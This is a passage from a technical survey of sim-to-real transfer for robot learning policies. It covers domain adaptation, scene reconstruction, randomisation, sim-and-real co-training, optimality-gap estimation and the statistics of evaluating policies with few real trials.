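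Zhao and colleagues also prove that matching the distributions and keeping the source error low are enough to keep the target error low if the correct answer depends on the input in the same way in both domains. A change of wall colour meets this condition, provided the features keep the details the task needs.

### Why the bound does not cover a moving robot

The bound compares two fixed sets of inputs, whereas a robot's actions affect which images it receives next. Suppose a policy makes a mistake on 1% of real images, and one mistake takes it into situations it has never trained on. Over 200 steps, it has only a 13% chance of making no mistakes. After the first mistake, its error rate may be far above 1%, because the bound's 1% refers to images from a successful run.

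Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Misjudging the gripper's position by a centimetre may not matter while the arm is above the tray, but may spoil the grasp at the last moment. An error rate counts both mistakes equally. He and Xu add that robots often observe only part of the state, choose from continuous actions and face changed dynamics, none of which fit the bound's assumptions. They use its three terms to diagnose failures, but not as a guarantee for control.

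### Rebuilding the real scene in the simulator

He and Xu report that scene reconstruction has largely displaced adversarial image translation. A team photographs the real scene and rebuilds it in the simulator, instead of restyling an artificial one. Many recent systems use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software fits the blobs to photographs and can then render the scene from new viewpoints.

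*SplatSim* (2024) uses such blobs in place of the simulator's usual surfaces. Policies trained only on its images succeeded in 86.25% of real trials on average, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. Few studies of zero-shot transfer include this comparison, which is valuable because it puts a lower limit of 11.25 percentage points on the shortfall. It does not separate the effect of the images from that of the simulated physics.

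Reconstruction preserves the colour and texture that randomisation would alter, but each model describes only one scene, so a team has to add variety afterwards. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Demonstration Generation with Gaussian Splatting Enables Robust One-Shot Manipulation*, generated varied demonstrations from a single real one. Policies trained on them had an average success rate of 87.8% across six kinds of change to the real scene, compared with 57.2% for policies trained on hundreds of real demonstrations with ordinary image editing for variety.

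RialTo, a 2024 system, also rebuilds moving parts, such as doors and drawers, and trains a policy in the simulated copy by reinforcement learning. According to He and Xu, it improved robustness by more than 67 percentage points over an imitation baseline across eight tasks. *Splat2Act* (2026) automates the process to adapt a general robot model to one user's scene and objects, and the only human work is capturing them.

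### Camera position and table height

A change in camera position differs from the changes in appearance discussed above because it makes the same object appear at different pixels. A policy that converts pixels to movements as before will reach for the wrong place. The policy therefore has to take the camera's position into account, whereas it can ignore a wall's colour.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares these kinds of variation in more than 10,000 real-world trials. It tests a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The model was trained only on simulated demonstrations, 100 for each of five two-armed tasks, such as stacking bowls. The table gives real-world success rates; the averages over the five tasks were calculated for this report.

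| What varied in training | Real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distracting objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background and table texture | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 34% |
| Everything | 38% |

Randomising table height and camera position helped most, although the real tests mainly varied the background, lighting, distractors, objects and object positions. This is probably partly because a simulated camera never sits exactly where the real one does. The ranking also depends on how widely each factor was varied, and there is no common unit for comparing a few centimetres of camera movement with a change of lamp.

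Jin and colleagues also tested how often to redraw the random values. Drawing a new camera position at every step instead of once per run raised the average real-world success rate from 21% to 27%, and doing the same for backgrounds raised it from 15% to 21%. Redrawing the lighting at every step made almost no difference. The team kept the table's height fixed within each run because changing it partway through, unlike changing the background, would affect how things move.

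More realistic rendering also helped, though the gain beyond a medium setting was small. Reinforcement learning in simulation had a larger effect. A retrained version of the model, with a different output format, succeeded in 5.6% of real trials after imitation alone, 33.4% after reinforcement learning in a plain simulator, and 42.8% when that simulator was randomised. The study had no policy trained on real data, so it is unknown how far these results fall short of what such a policy would achieve.

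*Point Bridge* (Haldar, Johannsmeier et al., 2026) removes appearance from the policy's input. A vision-language model uses the instruction to pick out the relevant objects in the image, and the policy receives only 3D points on those objects and on the gripper. In six real tasks, this improved zero-shot transfer by 39% for single-task policies and 44% for multi-task ones. Colour can still help to select an object, because the system selects objects before it discards the image. But a policy that receives only points could not distinguish a glossy floor from a matt one. The method also depends on good depth estimates and a calibrated camera.

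### Training on simulated and real demonstrations together

If a team has some real demonstrations, it can mix them with simulated ones and train a single policy to imitate both. This is called co-training, and its loss is a weighted sum:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{sim}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{real}}.$$

In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this on three tasks with a robot arm and three with a humanoid, using 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. They compared simulations built to resemble the real task with existing simulations of other scenes and tasks.

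| Training data | Average real success |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 45.3% |
| Real and existing simulations | 76.8% |
| Real and task-specific simulations | 81.1% |
| All three | 83.2% |

The overall gain is 38 percentage points. Much of it comes from one task, closing a cabinet door, which rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average gain is still 27 points.

The simulations did not have to match reality closely. For example, the humanoid's real camera had a fisheye distortion that the simulated one lacked. But viewpoint did matter, as Jin and colleagues also found. Using the simulator's default camera view instead of an approximately matched one reduced success from 67% to 56% on one task and from 95% to 70% on another.

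The weight $\alpha$ needs careful tuning. With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of moving a cup, the best value was 99%. Raising it towards 99.9% cut the success rate from 95% to 60%, so the small share of real data was essential.

### When a policy should tell simulation from reality

*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) examined what a policy learns when it is trained on simulated and real data together. The robot had to push a T-shaped block to a target position, guided by two cameras. With 10 real demonstrations, co-training raised the number of successes in 20 trials from 2 to 14, and with 50 it raised them from 10 to 19. With 150 real demonstrations, a policy trained on real data alone succeeded in all 20 trials.

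The team then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a policy's internal activity whether an image was simulated or real. The probes were right every time at the layer that encodes the images, and still right 74% to 93% of the time at the policy's last layer. The internal activity therefore differed between simulated and real images almost to the point of choosing an action, whereas a DANN is trained to remove that difference.

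A probe shows that information is present, but not that the policy uses it. To test this, Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator, so that they could remove each difference separately:

- When the physics differed, making the images identical lowered the success rate.
- Adding a label that told the policy which simulator it was in restored the performance.
- When the physics matched, making the images identical raised the success rate.

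So the policy benefited from telling the domains apart because they required different actions. Suppose that the same image calls for a push of 8 cm in simulation and 10 cm in reality. If a policy cannot tell the two apart and is trained to minimise squared error on equal amounts of both, it will push 9 cm in both. If 99% of its training samples are simulated, it will push about 8 cm. A policy given a domain label can push 10 cm on the real robot. This is a mild version of Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, in which aligned features also hide a difference that affects the correct output.

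Simulated data can still help a policy that can tell the domains apart. On the real robot, the policy's actions mostly resembled those in the real demonstrations, even when it had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. It seemed to use behaviour from the simulated demonstrations in situations that the real ones had missed. This would explain why adding more simulated data eventually stops helping, since the number of missed situations is limited. The policy must still share some features between the two domains, because it would gain nothing from simulation if it separated them completely.

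The evidence comes from one pushing task, and the loss from perfect rendering was small. Pushing is also unusually sensitive to friction. Wei and colleagues improved success by 15.5% by removing the physics mismatch, whereas Jin and colleagues found that realistic images mattered more than realistic physics in their tasks. Feature alignment may do little harm when a gripper holds an object firmly, because the same movement is then usually correct for the same view. The partial success of feature alignment in the GraspGAN experiments is consistent with this explanation.

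Alignment is therefore safest for differences that should not affect the action, such as wall colour. If the physics also differ, a team with real demonstrations can add a domain label, which takes almost no extra effort. Without real demonstrations, the policy would have no training data labelled "real", so the team has to correct the simulated physics or give the policy a memory so that it can infer the physics.

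## Testing whether a transferred policy is good or only tolerant

A policy that works on the real robot may be close to optimal, or it may only tolerate the differences between simulation and reality. Its success rate is often not enough to distinguish the two, because a slow, cautious policy can succeed every time.

### Four measurements

A test that separates the two needs four numbers, all on the same reward scale:

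- Nominal return: the policy's average return in the nominal simulator.
- Held-out return: its average return across simulator settings that it never trained on, such as unfamiliar combinations of parameters, longer delays or a second physics engine.
- Real return: its average return on the real system.
- Reference return: the best return that anyone can demonstrate or calculate for the real system.

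The nominal return minus the held-out return shows how much the policy depends on exact parameter values. Subtracting the real return from either simulated return gives a version of the transfer drop, and subtracting it from the reference return estimates the shortfall.

If the task has no natural reward on the real robot, a team can record success together with time, distance or energy. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting several such metrics alongside the success rate, as well as the test conditions, a statistical analysis and a description of how the policy fails.

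The robot should also be in the same condition for each policy. Ferede and colleagues flew each drone policy once on a full battery and twice more as it drained, so the loss of power was the same for every policy. Alternating between policies within one session is safer than testing them weeks apart, since OpenAI's robot hand performed far worse with the same policy a year later.

### Where the reference can come from

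A team can compute an optimum from a model of the real system, as Ferede and colleagues did for their drone's lap time. This optimum is only as accurate as the model, and it may be for an objective other than the policy's reward.

Another option is to compare the transferred policy with a specialist, a policy trained on the target system itself. The specialist's return is certainly achievable, but it may have had too little data to get near the optimum. Several transferred policies in earlier sections beat specialists trained only on real data. In those cases the estimated shortfall is negative, and the true shortfall remains unknown.

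Having a skilled human operate the hardware shows what it can do without requiring a training run. But people have slower reactions, often see through different cameras, and may not be trying to maximise the same reward. The MonoRace drone beat human champions, but that does not show it flew the fastest possible lap.

Together, these references bound the best achievable return. A specialist or a human sets a lower limit, and a computed optimum that leaves out only losses, such as drag, sets an upper limit. If the policy's return is 70, the specialist's is 80 and the computed optimum is 100, the policy falls between 10 and 30 short of the best achievable return.

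### Reading the pattern

In the table, "high" and "low" are relative to the reference return.

| Nominal return | Held-out return | Real return | Likely reading | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Overfitting to the simulator | Randomise the sensitive parameters |
| High | High | Low | A missing physical effect | Compare real and simulated motion, then improve the model |
| Low | Low | Low, with little drop | Conservatism | Narrow the ranges or add memory |
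| High | High | High | Success | Test the conditions the robot will meet later |

The two suggestions for failed transfer match He and Xu's advice to check for overly broad randomisation when a policy is conservative and to compare trajectories when it fails abruptly. Low returns everywhere can also come from unfinished training, so it is worth training for longer before narrowing any ranges.

The floor robot that drives at a speed of 0.5 shows the conservative pattern, with a return of 0.5 in every test against a reference of 1.0. Driving at 1.0 is optimal but not tolerant, and it would give high nominal and real returns but a low held-out return, a pattern not included in the table.

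Held-out tests matter most when a policy does well in the nominal simulator but badly on the robot, because the failure looks the same whether a parameter is slightly wrong or the simulator lacks an effect. The racing drones trained without randomisation failed this way, and varying existing parameters by only 10% fixed most of the problem, which suggests overfitting.

In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a controller to swing a pendulum up from a moving cart. It succeeded in a noiseless simulator, but on the hardware it switched the motor between nearly −10 and +10 volts in under 0.05 seconds. The cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke within about two seconds. Xu and Tran blame sensor noise and model mismatch. Adding noise to the simulator tests the first explanation, but a simulator without wheel slip cannot reproduce the damage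 that slipping causes.

Conservatism also appears in car racing. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that as friction randomisation widened, lap times tended to rise and the cars strayed less from the track. Randomising all the parameters of the car model gave slower laps and more straying than randomising friction alone, so the extra caution did not make the cars safer.

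### Why the best simulated score is too high

A nominal return can be misleading even if the simulator is right on average. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why. Suppose that training uses $n$ simulators drawn at random from $p(\xi)$, and let

$$\hat J_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, \xi_i)$$

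be a policy's average return in them. Its average over the whole distribution is $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$. The highest score in the sample is at least as high as the score of any particular policy $\pi$:

$$\max_{\pi'} \hat J_n(\pi') \ge \hat J_n(\pi).$$

Now average both sides over all the samples that could have been drawn. The right-hand side becomes $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$, since a random sample is correct on average for a fixed policy. The inequality holds for every $\pi$, including the one that is best for the whole distribution, so

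$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\pi'} \hat J_n(\pi')\right] - \max_{\pi} J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \ge 0.$$

Muratore and colleagues call $b_n$ the simulation optimisation bias. It arises because the optimiser picks whichever policy happens to suit the sampled simulators.

The bias is easy to calculate for the floor robot. With grips between 0.5 and 1.5 and the full slip penalty, the best speed for the whole range earns 0.5. If training uses one randomly drawn floor, the robot drives at that floor's grip and scores 1.0 on average, so the bias is 0.5. Those policies average −0.08 across the whole range because they slip half the time. With two sampled floors, the best speed is the lower of the two grips, which scores 0.83 on average and reduces the bias to 0.33.

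The bias never grows as simulators are added. A policy's average score over $n+1$ simulators equals the mean of the $n+1$ averages found by leaving out one simulator at a time. No single policy can have a higher mean than the best policies chosen separately for each smaller set. Drawing a fresh simulator for every episode therefore keeps the bias small, but does not correct for effects missing from every simulator.

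### Estimating the optimality gap

Muratore and colleagues turn this bias into a test of when to stop training. Their optimality gap is the distance from a policy to the best policy for the distribution:

$$G(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi).$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, so they estimate it from sampled simulators:

$$\hat G_n(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \hat J_n(\pi') - \hat J_n(\pi).$$

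If $\pi$ did not train on these simulators, the estimate is $G(\pi) + b_n$ on average, which overstates the gap. This is the safer error, but a single estimate can still be too low. In a toy example, someone must set a catapult for the lowest possible flight without knowing whether it is on Mars or Venus. With 30 sampled planets, the true gap was 4.23 m of extra height and the estimate was 4.97 m.

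The full method, SPOTA, works as follows:

1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a new set, and train a reference policy on it, starting from the candidate's weights. Do this 20 times.
3. In every simulator from the new sets, run the candidate and the reference with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record how much more the reference earns.
4. If a reference does worse than the candidate, its training must have fallen short. Look for a better reference among the other 19, and count the difference as zero if there is none.
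5. Resample the recorded differences many times to get an upper 95% confidence bound on their average.
6. If the bound is below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and train another candidate.

This takes a lot of computation because each round trains 21 policies. In the first round, the candidate trains on five simulators and each reference on one, so only a fifth of the simulators help train the policy that will run on the robot.

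The optimality gap also compares the candidate with the best policy for the distribution, not the best policy for the real system. At a speed of 0.5, the floor robot has an optimality gap of zero on the wide range, but its shortfall on the real floor is 0.5. A method that reduced the gap to zero would therefore remove none of this conservatism.

The number of simulators per reference changes what the estimate measures. When each reference has only one simulator, the references are specialists and the estimate approximates the candidate's average regret, but with many simulators they become compromises like the candidate. For the floor robot at 0.5, the average estimate falls from 0.5 with one floor per reference to 0.33 with two, and approaches zero with more floors, although the robot still drives at the same speed. SPOTA adds simulators in every round, so its bound can fall even when the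 candidates do not improve. To learn about the shortfall, a team would do better to keep one simulator per reference.

### Two tests on hardware

Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two real machines. The Ball-Balancer uses two motors to tilt a plate and bring a ball to its centre, and the Cart-Pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They set thresholds of 50 and 60 for the bound on the gap, and the final policies had bounds of 46.42 and 55.14. The reward is at most 1 per step over 2,000 or 2,500 steps, so these bounds are about 2% of the highest possible return, or up to 6% if later rewards are discounted as in training.

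Each policy had 40 runs on the Ball-Balancer, from eight starting positions, and 10 on the Cart-Pole. Policies trained only on the nominal model solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real systems they succeeded in only two Ball-Balancer runs and no Cart-Pole runs. The policies from SPOTA and from EPOpt, which trains on the worst simulators, transferred in most cases.

These results support randomisation more than the stopping rule, since EPOpt worked without it. They also don't show the best achievable return on either machine. All the policies lost more return on the Cart-Pole, and the team suspects that the cause was wear in the plastic gear that drives the cart. No simulator included that wear, so the estimated gap could not reflect it. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the training distribution covers the real system, which nobody can guarantee.

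### What a few robot trials can show

Real returns come from few trials, and the uncertainty is often larger than the differences that teams want to measure. For $k$ successes in $n$ independent trials, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

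An observed success rate of 90% therefore means different things at different sample sizes.

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |

Even 20 successes in 20 trials leave a lower bound of 83.2%, according to *Physical AI*.

An estimated shortfall is the difference between two such numbers, so it is even less certain. Suppose a transferred policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and a specialist succeeds in all 20. If two failures were distributed at random among the 40 trials, both would fall to the same policy about half the time, so this result is not evidence for or against a shortfall. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing true success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy.

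Few experiments come close to this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learning methods for robot hands. Of the 89 that included tests on hardware, 19 did not report the number of trials. Among papers that reported the number of trials per task or condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15.

It helps to match the trials by starting both policies from the same object positions, because the analysis can then focus on the positions where only one succeeds. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points in success rate, assuming that the policies disagree in 30% of pairs.

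Scoring partial progress helps too, because two policies that both fail may fail very differently. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, combine such scores with a test that can stop early:

1. Start with an evidence score of 1.
2. Run both policies once, and grade each run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the evidence by $1 + \xi(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$, where $r$ is the grade and $\xi$ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier runs.
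4. Stop and declare the new policy better if the evidence reaches 20. Otherwise, repeat until the budget runs out.

If the new policy is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check after every pair of runs. With an ordinary test, checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first good one would produce far more false discoveries. On large sets of existing evaluations, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of runs.

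Simulated trials can sometimes replace some real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs a few real runs with simulated runs of the same situations, then uses many more simulated runs to narrow the interval estimate of real performance. Abuelsamen reports that this saves up to a quarter of the real trials if the paired results agree closely, and none if they are unrelated.

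Running more trials of one policy does not show how much the results would change if the policy were trained again. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares four training runs of the same model on the same data, differing only in their random seed. In ten trials of each resulting policy, the arm started moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times, although the models' prediction errors on held-out data differed by only about 1%.

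### Choosing among checkpoints

Training saves many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and someone has to pick one. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) describes the usual process for walking robots. The simulated reward levels off but keeps fluctuating, and the checkpoint with the highest reward is not reliably the best on the robot, so the team tries several until one walks well.

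Trying checkpoints on the robot is a sensible way to reduce the shortfall, since it selects for real return. But the best checkpoint's score is biased upward, for the same reason as the best simulated score. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 20 trials, the best score will be about 93% on average. Running the chosen checkpoint again and reporting only the new trials removes this bias.

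Some papers acknowledge selection bias without removing it. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) chose one of six checkpoints using 100 test scenarios per task, then reported that checkpoint's scores on the same scenarios. It notes that its confidence intervals do not correct for the selection.

Real trials are also scarce. Teams at a 2026 robotics competition could test on the robot only a few times a day, and *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from the competition, calls predicting the best checkpoint an open problem. A simulator can help if its scores rise and fall with real ones. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) measures this with a correlation coefficient and points out that when the correlation is low, every change must be tested on the robot. Simulated and real scores can differ greatly. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and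 47 of 50 real ones.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects among training runs by their success in simulation with random noise added to the actions. Some of its policies had learned to turn a peg by dropping it over the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but needed timing the real gripper could not match. Success under noise correlated well with real performance. But because the test measures tolerance, it could favour a slow policy over a faster one that would also have worked.

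For policies that imitate demonstrations, the usual substitute for real trials is the prediction error on held-out demonstrations. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) compared this error with the results of 1,800 real trials, using ten checkpoints for each of three tasks and two kinds of policy. For one kind, checkpoints with a lower error tended to have a lower success rate. The paper proposes a score that ignores deviations no larger than those between successful demonstrations in similar situations, and gives less weight to everything after a serious deviation. This score ranked the checkpoints better than prediction error did for both kinds of policy.

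Kim and colleagues measure regret against the checkpoint that did best in 30 real trials. That reference score is itself selected, as the highest among only ten checkpoints from one training run. A regret of zero therefore means that the method picked the best of those ten, which may still perform far below the optimum. Kim and colleagues say that the selected checkpoints still need testing on the robot.

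### How well published claims are tested

He and Xu's grading of 185 transfer claims shows which of these checks are common. In 145 claims, the comparison isolated the transferred element: the conditions differed only in what was transferred and used the same amount of target data. Only 15 of those also gave the number of trials or training runs and a measure of spread. Of the 43 simulation-to-reality claims, 34 isolated the transferred element, and three of those also reported spread.

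Among the papers they had collected, He and Xu found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims, though replications may exist elsewhere. They count a replication as independent only if a group with no shared authors reruns the specific comparison under closely matched conditions, so using the same method on a new robot does not count.

The percentages do not describe the whole field, because one rater did the primary grading and the papers were hand-picked, with none added after July 2026. A team that reported no measure of spread may still have repeated its experiment.

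The grades also do not require a reference return. A claim of zero-shot transfer can earn the top grade with a comparison of policies with and without randomisation and a reported spread. The comparison shows whether randomisation helped, but the better policy could still have a large shortfall.
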